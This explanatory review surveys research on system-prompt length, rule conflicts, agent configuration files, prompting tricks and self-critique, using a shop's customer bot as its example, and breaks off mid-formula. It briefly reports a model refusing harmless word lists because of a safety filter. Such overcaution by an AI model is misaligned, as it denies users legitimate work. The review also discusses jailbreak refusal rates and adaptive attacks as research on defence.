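System prompts tend to grow. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) describes how developers respond to a bad reply in testing by adding an instruction to prevent another. The shop's engineer starts with four rules, adds one against naming competitors when the bot recommends a competitor's kettle, and adds another when it jokes with an angry customer. Each addition makes sense, because a model can't follow a policy it hasn't been given. A year later the prompt has forty rules, and the team assumes it covers more dangers than the original did.

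A longer prompt usually has more rules to obey, more pairs of rules that might conflict, and more text to read. These problems have different remedies. Deleting rules helps when there are too many, but when two rules contradict each other, someone has to decide which takes priority. Most comparisons of short and long prompts don't separate the three problems. For example, *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that models did worse on longer prompts, but longer prompts are also likely to contain more rules.

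### Two ways to count obedience

Per-rule compliance is the share of individual rules that a model's responses obey. The perfect-response rate is the share of responses that obey every rule in the prompt. Suppose the bot obeys each rule 98% of the time, and breaking one rule makes it no more likely to break another. With 80 rules, the perfect-response rate is:

0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.20

The average reply breaks 1.6 of the 80 rules, and four in five replies break at least one. If the prompt had four rules, 92% of replies would obey all of them, and if it had forty, 45% would. For 99% of replies to obey all 80 rules, the bot would have to break each rule no more than about once in 8,000 replies.

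Neither per-rule compliance nor the perfect-response rate is much use for judging how well a bot follows a single safety rule. If a bot obeys 79 of its 80 rules in every reply and always breaks the other one, its per-rule compliance is 98.75% and its perfect-response rate is zero, whether the broken rule forbids exclamation marks or promises of a refund. The shop needs to know how often the bot breaks the refund rule, and whether that changes as the engineer adds other rules. If several rules are critical, the shop can calculate a perfect-response rate for those alone.

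### How many rules can a model follow?

The most direct test of rule count is by Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. Eliav wrote the rules in four formats (markdown, plain text, prose and a table) and put them in either the system prompt or the user's message, for 4,800 trials in all. The perfect-response rates were:

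| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

The percentages imply that four of the 800 essays at 80 rules were perfect. None were perfect at 120 or 160 rules, so Eliav is almost right to describe the rate as zero from 80 rules on.

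Having more rules to break explains only part of this fall. If Claude Sonnet 5 had obeyed each rule as reliably at 40 rules as it did at 10, about 77% of its essays would have been perfect, instead of 24%. The extra rules must have made some of the others harder to obey, even though most of the extra rules concerned only single words.

Reformatting the rules didn't solve any model's compliance problems. Markdown had no consistent advantage over plain text, and Qwen 35B did slightly better with plain text. Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse when the rules were in prose or a table, often because it printed a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of an essay. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's per-rule compliance by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini's by 8.7. A team can easily test both placements, but the better one for its current model may not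 be better for the next.

Tests with simpler rules give very different results. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models could write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. At 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. When Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) repeated the test on newer models, some included all 500. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Arize, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, concludes that prompts can now be extremely detailed.

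That conclusion doesn't carry over to harder rules. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on 1 to 12 rules, such as avoiding a particular letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. GPT-5.5 was again the best model, but at seven rules, fewer than half its responses followed all of them. 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer. The same model can therefore manage thousands of one kind of rule but usually fail to follow all seven of another. A model can lengthen a report to fit in one more word, but a rule about every sentence restricts everything it writes.

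Across all 15 models, each added rule cut per-rule compliance to about 92% of its previous level. At eight rules, per-rule compliance was 41% and the perfect-response rate 5.7%. (Multiplying 41% by itself eight times gives less than 0.1%. The real rate was higher largely because a few strong models did much better than the average.)

Real system prompts contain different kinds of rules. Qi and colleagues tested models on prompts from 50 applications, including the code editor Cursor. With a customer's request added, the prompts averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 rules. No model followed more than 59.8% of the rules, or followed every rule in more than 27.2% of its responses. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones should do better, but the test shows that following a dozen realistic rules can be much harder than including a hundred required words.

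A team that measures its own bot should use ordinary code, where it can, to check whether the bot follows its rules. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested models on up to ten rules at once. Kutomanov (2026) reports in *Instruction Capacity* that, with ten rules, an LLM judge rated 65.7% of responses perfect, while a program found that only 21.3% were.

### When rules conflict

By the time the shop has forty rules, some will probably conflict. An early rule might require the bot to quote the returns policy in full, and a later one might limit replies to under 60 words. If the policy is 200 words long, no model can follow both.

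*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested three models on sets of 1 to 20 rules chosen at random. The share of rules followed fell from about 96% with one rule to 60% with twenty for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. The paper attributes most of this drop to conflicts between rules. In one case, GPT-5-mini followed an instruction to write its answer as JSON, a data format, and this alone made four of the other seven rules impossible to satisfy.

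Much of that fall was unavoidable. The rules came from a pool of 22, in which 15 pairs were impossible to satisfy together. A random set of 20 contains about 12 of those pairs on average, so even a flawless model would have broken many rules. The result is a fair warning about unreviewed prompts, but it overstates how badly models follow a consistent set of rules.

Rules can also interfere without contradicting each other. If a model obeys each of two rules 90% of the time and the failures are unrelated, it will obey both 81% of the time. If it obeys both only 50% of the time, the 31-point difference is interference. Anand and Chattaraj found such interference in roughly 12% of the pairs that could be satisfied together, although their confidence interval, 4.6% to 11.6%, excludes that estimate. For example, the models never wrote both exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions,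 even though it was possible to do both.

#### IBM's conflict score

Elder and colleagues, who work at IBM, propose a score that developers could check before adding a rule. A model answers the same query under every possible pair of the prompt's rules, several times each. For a prompt with *k* rules, the score is:

score = (1/*k*) Σ *c*ᵢⱼ, summed over all *i* ≠ *j*

Here *c*ᵢⱼ measures how often the model broke at least one of rules *i* and *j*. With Llama 3.3 70B, the average score rose from 0.24 for two rules to 2.03 for ten, while per-rule compliance fell from 88% to 66%. Elder and colleagues conclude that growing conflict explains part of the fall.

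The rise in the score is weak evidence for this, because the formula makes the score grow with the number of rules. If every pair fails equally often, a ten-rule prompt scores nine times as high as a two-rule prompt. Dividing the ten-rule score of 2.03 by nine gives 0.23 per pair, so the average pair failed no more often in the longer prompts. Two unrelated rules would also score 0.23 if a model obeyed each of them 88% of the time. The score therefore mostly reflects how hard each rule is on its own. Developers can still use it to compare prompts with the same number of rules, since prompts with higher scores tended to get worse compliance.

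Two other studies suggest that the number of rules matters even when the rules don't conflict. Vasileva screened out incompatible combinations and found that the remaining failures were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of rules. Kutomanov asked GPT-4o mini to replace certain words with others in a meaningless text, so that no rule could contradict another. The model could handle only about 37 of these rules before its accuracy fell below 95%. Removing contradictions from the shop's prompt would help, but forty compatible rules would still be harder to follow than four.

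#### Repairing the prompt or the reply

Anand and Chattaraj tested prompt compilation, in which an LLM rewrites the list of rules once, grouping similar rules, merging duplicates and stating which rule wins when two conflict. For prompts with 8 to 20 rules, this raised GPT-5-mini's per-rule compliance by 11.0 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3. Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance fell by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. Even after the rewrite, GPT-5-mini broke about two-thirds of the rules in 20-rule prompts.

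Compilation can weaken safety rules because the LLM decides which rules take priority. It might rank a friendly tone above the ban on promising refunds. The shop's engineer should set those priorities, and can do the rest of the tidying by hand.

Elder and colleagues instead repaired the reply, a method they call instruction boosting. In the most effective practical version, the model rewrites its first answer five times and an LLM judge picks the rewrite that seems to obey the most rules. This raised per-rule compliance by at most 7 points with two rules and 4 points with ten. With ten rules, Llama 3.3 70B reached 70% compliance, and would have reached 75% if a program that checked the rules correctly had chosen the rewrite. Vasileva found that retries and self-correction let models handle only one or two more rules before most responses failed, and that planning before writing made no difference.

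### Does the order of the rules matter?

Engineers often put the most important rule first, or repeat it at the end. The evidence that one position is best for every model is weak. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that models favoured earlier rules most strongly at 150 to 200 rules, and hardly at all when there were few. Elder and colleagues found that position had no consistent effect with ten rules, and Vasileva found almost no effect in the models tested.

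*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did find differences by rule position in prompts with up to 20 rules. The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models tended to do better on early rules, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better on later ones. Nearly all the models did worse when the prompt had more than 15 rules. A rule can be eighteenth only in a prompt with at least 18 rules, so some of the apparent advantage of early rules may just reflect the difficulty of long lists.

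Repeating rules has better support, especially in long conversations. Kutomanov's review describes a 2024 test in which models had to keep following formatting rules from earlier in a dialogue. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. A slightly longer prompt can work better than a shorter one if the extra text repeats a rule the model would otherwise stop following.

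### Does more text make a model less reliable?

Eliav's second experiment kept the task simple and varied the amount of text. Eliav generated an encyclopedia of 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could know the answers from training. The models received between about 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of this text and answered three kinds of question. Some asked for a fact stated in the text, some included a false claim, such as the wrong width for a star, and some asked for a fact the text didn't contain.

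Up to about 64,000 tokens, the models answered at least 98% of the first kind of question correctly. Beyond that length, accuracy fell for some models and formats. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 38% right with plain text, compared with 82% to 87% in the other formats.

The models never invented a missing fact in 5,760 attempts, and they rarely agreed with a false claim. But they declined to answer more often as prompts got longer. On the questions with a false claim, Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from zero at 2,000 tokens to 14% at 16,000, 70% at 64,000 and 90% at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 79% at 512,000. Gemini 3.5 Flash never went above 35%. These refusals make the absence of invented facts less reassuring, because a model that declined every question would also invent none.

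This was reference text, not rules, and very few system prompts are that long. The shop's forty rules might take up 2,000 tokens, a length at which the models had little trouble. The result matters more if the engineer pastes the entire product catalogue into the system prompt just in case. The bot might then tell a customer that it can't find a returns deadline that is in the prompt.

### Configuration files for coding agents

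Coding agents provide a test closer to everyday work. Developers often give them standing instructions in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. Guides recommend keeping these files short and putting important rules in particular places.

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested such advice in 1,650 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code. The file told the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". Without the file, no function had the comment. McMillan then varied the length of the file around this rule, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

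| Length of the file | Functions with the required comment |
|---|---|
| 25 lines | 60.0% |
| 100 lines | 65.2% |
| 250 lines | 67.7% |
| 500 lines | 64.0% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The rule's position in the file had no detectable effect, and neither did splitting the instructions across several files. Even with a second file telling the agent not to put such comments inside functions, compliance was 64.1%, compared with 63.7% without it. The study could have missed small effects, particularly of length, for which it had only a 70% chance of detecting a 10-point change.

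The task mattered much more. The agent added the comment to 71.3% of functions when building a new dashboard, but only 45.1% when reworking an existing sidebar. The odds of compliance also tended to fall during a session, by an average of 5.6% for each additional function. McMillan noticed this pattern only after collecting the data, and it didn't appear in every task. A short test at the start of a session could easily miss the decline.

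An agent that obeys a file doesn't necessarily do better work. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave four coding agents real programming tasks with and without these files. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4%, while files written by an LLM lowered it by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on another. All three differences could be due to chance. Some people, including McMillan, repeat a harsher version of the finding, that the files reduce success.

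The agents did follow the instruction files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the project's files. Instruction files written by an LLM raised costs by 20% to 23%. A file's length had no significant effect on the results. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that the agent needs and can't find elsewhere in the project. The same advice would suit the shop, since telling its bot to "be helpful" probably changes nothing.

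### Does safety text reduce harm?

Nearly all of these experiments measure how well models follow harmless rules. A model that uses the word "synergy" after being told not to may still refuse to help someone tamper with a kettle's safety cut-out, because its developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests. A persistent attacker may also get harmful help from a model that follows formatting rules perfectly.

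The kind of rule probably matters. Many safety rules are prohibitions, and Kutomanov cites a 2026 experiment in which compliance with prohibitions hardly fell when a model also had a harder task to do. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of an answer. Other safety rules have conditions, such as "if a customer reports a burn, tell them to get medical help before discussing a refund". In the tests by Qi and colleagues, the model with the best per-rule compliance, o1-mini, obeyed 59.8% of plainly stated rules but only 37.5% of conditional ones.

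Some evidence supports adding text to protect a particular rule. Firmer wording helped in tests by McCauley and colleagues, and repeating the security rules seemed to help in tests by Deep and colleagues, though neither made a rule unbreakable. Neither result shows that thirty-six more rules on other subjects would help.

More text can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In Arize's test, Claude Opus 4.7 refused more often as the list of ordinary words grew, apparently because a safety filter reacted to certain combinations of words. Arize had to remove suspicious words and retry many requests to finish the test. A system prompt that names dozens of forbidden topics might cause the same problem, but Arize didn't test one.

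None of these studies compares how often a bot causes harm with four safety rules and with forty. A good test would use at least three prompts: one with four safety rules, one with forty, and one with the same four plus enough harmless text to match the length of the forty-rule prompt. The padded prompt would let researchers separate the effect of the rules from the effect of length. They would test each prompt with adaptive attacks and with innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to descale a kettle with acid. They would count needless refusals as well as harmful replies, because otherwise a bot that refused everything would look the safest.

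The belief that a longer, more explicit system prompt makes a system safer *holds in part* for reliability. Adding a missing rule can greatly change a model's behavior, as the "// @tracked" comment shows. But each added rule tends to make the model follow the others less reliably, and length has no clear benefit of its own. For safety, the claim that forty rules protect better than four is *untested* in these studies.

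The shop can leave its next rule out of the prompt if ordinary code can enforce it. Otherwise, the engineer should rerun the tests for the existing rules after adding it, because a new rule about competitors could weaken an old one about refunds. Eliav suggests redesigning a prompt once it reaches about 40 rules, for example by splitting them between several steps, but hasn't yet tested whether splitting them restores compliance. A bot with hard rules or a weaker model could need a redesign much sooner.

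## Do expert roles, politeness, threats and "think step by step" make answers more reliable?

Besides rules, the shop's engineer might include lines in the system prompt telling the bot that it is a world-class returns specialist, that a wrong answer will get it shut down, and that it should think step by step. Many engineers believe such lines make answers more reliable, even though they give the model no information about kettles or refunds. Early experiments reported gains from several of these tricks, but some of the gains were smaller than they looked, and models have changed a lot since.

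### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima, Gu and colleagues made "think step by step" famous in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022). They placed the phrase at the start of the model's answer, let the model continue, and then used a second prompt to get the final answer. With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

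They tried 16 phrases on MultiArith, including some that had nothing to do with reasoning:

| Phrase before the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "Let's think about this logically." | 74.5% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |

The last two rows matter because they show that adding just any text would not have helped.

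"Think step by step" worked because a model does a limited amount of calculation for each token. Suppose a customer bought a £38 kettle at 15% off and asks how much a refund would be. A model that answers at once has to calculate £32.30 within the few tokens it takes to write the price. If it first writes that 15% of £38 is £5.70, that figure becomes part of the input, and only a subtraction remains. As Holtzman and Tan explain, people use phrases like "think step by step" just before they work something out, so a model trained on their writing is likely to continue with the working.

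Part of the reported benefit came from how the researchers collected answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, "think step by step" seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But guessing would get about half right, so the 12.7% mostly reflects answers given in an unusable form. When Kojima and colleagues asked for the answer in a different way, the model scored 54.3% without the phrase and 52.3% with it. On MultiArith, the same change made little difference, so the gain there was real.

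*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) later confirmed the pattern by pooling results from more than 100 papers and testing 14 models on 20 datasets. Writing out the reasoning helped a lot with mathematics and logic, but much less with other tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

"Think step by step" could also make answers less accurate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested it as a comparison in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. On 24 fairly simple tasks, it cut GPT-4's average accuracy from 80.75% to 59.72%.

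#### Models that already reason

Developers have since trained many models to write out their reasoning before they answer, which works better than asking for it in a prompt. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B did worse when a system prompt told it to plan its response first. The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to think before responding, and it easily beat the 70B model.

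Built-in reasoning can even help with factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that switching it on improved GPT-5's accuracy by 21.3% on SimpleQA and by 50.3% on FRAMES, whose questions require several linked facts. (The title refers to making the reasoning longer, which is a different matter from switching it on.)

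More reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on tasks involving individual characters, with worked examples in the prompt. Given four examples, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% with reasoning off and 88.6% with it on, while Gemma 4 31B did about equally well either way on the four easiest tasks. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarizes a benchmark in which extra reasoning generally helped with algorithms, arithmetic and formal logic, but often did little for simple factual questions.

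An engineer can usually use a reasoning model's effort setting to adjust how much it reasons. This is more dependable than a phrase like "think step by step", which may stop working on the next version. Whether the written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer is a separate question.

The belief that "think step by step" makes answers more reliable *holds in part*. The phrase greatly improved answers to multi-step problems when models would otherwise have answered immediately. It should help much less with models that already reason before answering.

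### Politeness

Experiments on politeness have had conflicting results. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) summarizes 2024 tests by Yin and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 prompts at eight levels of politeness. Accuracy was 76.47% at the rudest level and 75.82% at the politest. The lowest and highest scores, 73.86% and 79.09%, came from the third and fourth levels. Because those levels are adjacent, the difference looks more like sensitivity to particular wordings than an effect of politeness.

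Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in an earlier paper also called *Mind Your Tone*, found that rudeness helped. On only 50 questions, GPT-4o got 84.8% right with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones, a gap equivalent to two questions. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) ran 570 questions through GPT-4o ten times in each tone. The averages were 89.04% for rude prompts and 88.70% for polite ones, a gap of about two questions in 570.

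*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found the opposite tendency. Neutral or very polite prompts beat very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, although most of the differences were small. Very rude prompts made GPT and Llama models worse at philosophy questions, while Gemini's accuracy hardly changed with tone.

#### The Wharton test

The first of the Prompting Science Reports from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School helps explain these conflicts. Meincke and colleagues used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. At temperature zero, they asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini every question 100 times with each of four prompts. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

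They then scored the same answers by three standards. The strictest required a model to answer a question correctly in all 100 runs, the next in at least 90, and the loosest in a majority (at least 51). Developers sometimes use a far more lenient standard, PASS@100, which requires only one correct answer in 100 attempts.

The choice of standard can decide whether a trick seems to work. Suppose the shop's engineer adds "please" to the prompt and gets these invented results:

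| Question | Correct in 100 runs, without "please" | Correct in 100 runs, with "please" |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a damaged kettle | 45 | 60 |
| Deadline for an unwanted kettle | 100 | 85 |

Adding "please" leaves the average at 72.5, but it raises the number of passes from one to two under the majority standard and lowers it from one to zero under the strictest. The shop should care more about the strict result for returns deadlines, because a wrong answer there costs a customer money.

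With a line specifying the answer's format, GPT-4o scored about 22 percentage points above a random guesser's 25% under the majority standard. Under the strictest standard it scored only 5 points above 25%, and that gap could be due to chance. But 25% is too high a baseline for the strictest standard, because someone who guessed afresh every time would almost never get a question right 100 times in a row and would score close to zero.

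Switching between "Please" and "I order you" had large effects on individual questions. GPT-4o's accuracy moved 61 points in one direction on one question and 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These effects nearly cancelled out over all 198 questions. The two wordings were compared for both models under all three standards, and only one of the six differences was statistically significant. That was GPT-4o mini's better accuracy with "Please" under the majority standard.

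Meincke and colleagues don't know why wording had such a strong effect on particular questions. One possible reason is that temperature zero makes the 100 runs very similar. If two answers to a question are almost equally likely, any small change in wording might flip most of the runs at once.

The belief that either politeness or rudeness makes answers more reliable is *false* as a general rule. Most of these tests used GPT-4o or older models, so newer ones may respond differently, but nothing suggests a consistent benefit from either.

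### Emotional appeals, threats and tips

Li and colleagues popularized emotional appeals with 11 sentences to add to a prompt, such as "This is very important to my career". They reported relative improvements of 8% on Instruction Induction, the set of 24 simple tasks, and 115% on 21 harder tasks from the BIG-Bench collection.

Both figures use the best of the 11 sentences for each task, chosen after seeing the scores. With the original human-written prompts and no worked examples, the six models' average accuracy on the simple tasks was 51.65%. Adding a sentence raised this to 51.98% on average, and the best sentence for each task raised it to 55.24%. GPT-4 did slightly worse with the average sentence than with none. When the prompt included worked examples, the average sentence helped more, by about 2 points.

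Choosing the best result creates an apparent gain even when the sentences have no effect. If each score varied randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 11 would beat the true average by about 3.2 points. For the same reason, an engineer who tries eleven openings and keeps the best one will usually see its score fall when testing it again.

The 115% appears to be the average of two percentage gains in the published BIG-Bench scores, where zero means random guessing and 100 means expert performance. The best sentences raised the average score for human-written prompts from 10.16 to 11.92, a gain of 17%. For program-written prompts, which did very badly to begin with, the average rose from 2.39 to 7.47, a gain of 213%.

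Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, tested newer models on six benchmarks, putting an emotional sentence before each question, such as "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!" On GSM8K, DeepSeek scored 94.97% without an emotional sentence and between 94.62% and 95.42% with one, depending on the emotion. Effects varied more on questions about social situations, but no emotion consistently helped. A small program that learned to choose an emotion for each question produced modest gains, which suggests that the effects are not entirely random.

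Threats and offers of money do no better. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) put short messages, including one promising a $1,000 reward, before a wide range of tasks. The five models were old, and an LLM judge scored their work. Rewards, guilt and threats of punishment improved some models' work but did not help consistently. Discouragement had a clearer effect. Models wrote less and did worse when told the task was meaningless or too difficult.

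A threat can also make a model less likely to indicate when it can't determine an answer. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave models short texts about ordinary people who shared a celebrity's name. The text might mention only that the person had joined a choir. When the instructions asked for the occupation stated or implied in the text, the correct label was "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often than when the person had an invented name.

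Wang and Song then added a warning that annotators with low accuracy would lose their place on the project. This raised the rate of unsupported labels by 8.7 points, even though the warning didn't mention abstaining. Offering a bonus for every label other than "cannot determine" raised the rate by 12.4 points. That effect is less surprising because the bonus explicitly rewarded guessing, which also means it isn't a fair test of an ordinary tip. If the shop threatens its bot over wrong answers, the bot might invent a warranty period when it should say it has no information.

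The belief that emotional appeals, threats or tips make answers more reliable is *false*. Their average effects are small or inconsistent, and a threat can encourage the guessing it was meant to prevent.

### Expert roles

Some papers from 2023 and 2024 also reported gains from telling a model that it is an expert, according to *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026). But in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions, using models from four families, and found that adding a role didn't improve performance.

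Hu and colleagues found that roles could make factual answers worse. They tested six models with 12 roles, written at several lengths. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% with no role to 68.0% with the shortest descriptions and 66.3% with the longest. They suggest that a role pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

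Roles did better on MT-Bench, where an LLM judge scores written answers out of ten. Scores rose by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering, but fell by 0.65 for coding. MT-Bench has only ten questions in each category, so these differences are rough. The gains don't necessarily mean the answers were more accurate. Hu and colleagues say the science and engineering answers added no new facts and scored higher because the judge preferred their more structured format.

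Almost any role improved reasoning, coding and science answers from two models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. An expert role that matched the question helped little more than an unrelated one, so the extra text seems to have mattered more than the claim to expertise.

A role can change how often a model refuses requests. The longest description of a "Safety Monitor" role raised refusals on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, from 53.2% to 70.9%. The model still did not refuse 29% of a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker could adapt to the role, so Hu and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a role is the most effective way to manage jailbreaks. The two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs refused nothing, with or without the role.

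The belief that an expert role makes answers more reliable is *false* for factual accuracy, at least for the mostly small or older models tested here. It *holds in part* for style and format. The shop's "returns specialist" may sound more professional but still give the same wrong deadline.

### Formatting and phrasing

Models also respond to seemingly trivial features of a prompt. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (Motger, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which changing only the prompt's format altered a model's accuracy, or even its rank among other models.

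Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026), in *PromptResponse*, gave GPT-4o five versions of 164 Python programming tasks and ran each version ten times:

| Version of the tasks | Tasks solved in all ten runs | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 79.9% | 90.1% |
| Markdown | 78.7% | 89.0% |
| Original | 75.0% | 88.6% |
| YAML, another structured format | 73.2% | 87.3% |
| Rewritten by a small LLM | 63.4% | 74.8% |

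The JSON version beat the original by about eight tasks under the strict standard and by only 1.5 points on average. The rewritten version did much worse, although the model that rewrote the tasks was told to make them clearer. GPT-4o failed all ten attempts on 18.3% of the rewritten tasks, compared with 3.7% of the originals, so some rewrites had probably lost or changed a necessary detail. An engineer who asks one model to improve another's prompt should compare the two versions before using the new one.

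Zhao and colleagues similarly found that adding an emotional sentence barely affected GSM8K scores, but paraphrasing the question lowered them in every case, by up to about 8 points.

Motger and colleagues tried to predict a prompt's performance from its grammar and vocabulary. They had a model write 9,000 versions of 100 pairs of definitions, then used these in prompts for sorting software requirements into two types. Measurements such as word length and sentence structure predicted about 40% of the variation in performance across five small open-weight models. Prompts did worse when they contained many noun compounds, long words and lists joined by "and". Varied vocabulary made no difference.

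The 40% may be too high. Each original pair had 90 rewrites, and the researchers didn't keep a pair's rewrites together when they divided the data for training and testing, so the predictor may have partly learned which originals worked well. The study also covered only one task, but its advice to express one idea at a time is easy to follow. The shop could replace "damaged goods return eligibility window" with "how long a customer has to return damaged goods".

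### Can prompting be a science?

Many of these tricks fail on new models or in larger tests. Thureck and colleagues cite a warning from Kosch and Feger about "prompt-hacking", in which researchers reword a prompt until they get the result they want. Picking the best of 11 emotional sentences after seeing the scores carries the same risk.

Holtzman and Tan reply that experiments with prompts can be proper behavioural science, because they can prove a claim wrong. After an early study credited GPT-4 with impressive new abilities, other researchers compared its performance on closely related tasks. Without looking inside the model, they found, for example, that it could decode a simple cipher but had trouble encoding text with it.

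The original work on "Let's think step by step" also meets this standard. Kojima and colleagues made a specific claim about the phrase, compared it with irrelevant phrases, and repeated the main result on Google's PaLM, whose accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 25.5% to 66.1%. The phrase is now dated, but the discovery was useful, and Holtzman and Tan trace the training of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 back to it.

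### What wording still does well

Wording is a good way to control the form of an answer. Meincke and colleagues found that removing the formatting instruction lowered GPT-4o's strict pass rate by 8.6 points but made no significant difference under the majority standard. The instruction seems to have made answers more consistent without adding knowledge. For the shop, asking for the deadline as a number of days on its own line would also make the reply easier for a program to check.

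Wording can also supply information that the model lacks. Unlike a threat, a reminder can tell the model what mistake to avoid. Wang and Song reminded the model that the person in the text might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure. This eliminated the unsupported labels that the celebrity names had caused, but made gender labels less reliable.

The shop's engineer could make a similar change by telling the bot to ask whether an item is damaged before giving a return deadline. A customer who asks how long they have to return a kettle may not mention its condition, so the correct answer could be 30 days or 60. The instruction resolves that ambiguity if the bot follows it, whereas calling the bot a world-class specialist doesn't. The engineer should test the instruction on questions other than the ones that prompted it.

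## Can a model check its own answers, or another model's?

However well an engineer words the prompt, the shop's bot will sometimes give a wrong deadline. The engineer could try to catch the mistake before the customer sees it by asking the bot to criticize its own answer or state its confidence, or by having a second model approve each reply. If a wrong deadline still gets through, the engineer could read the bot's written reasoning to find out why. Engineers commonly trust all of these checks, but some work much better than others.

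### Asking a model to critique its own answer

A self-critique prompt is an instruction to a model to look for problems in its answer and write a better one. Its value depends on whether the model gets new information before it revises, such as an error message from running a program it wrote. If the model is only asked to check its answer carefully, it must judge the answer with the same knowledge it used to write it, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction.

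Some early papers reported that self-critique greatly improved reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that several of those experiments had used the answer key. Once a model got a question right, the researchers stopped it from revising. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with and without this help:

| Model and test | First answer | After one critique | After two critiques | With the answer key |
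|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

With the answer key, revision could only help, because the model never had a chance to change a right answer. The shop has no answer key for a live question. GPT-3.5's accuracy probably collapsed on the common-sense test because asking a model to review its choice nudges it towards another option, and the wrong options there often look plausible.

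Huang and colleagues also found that some critique prompts explained the task better than the original prompt. On one constrained writing task, critique raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, the score was 81.8 without critique and 75.1 with it.

#### Why accurate models have more to lose

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for the effect of a revision. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils:

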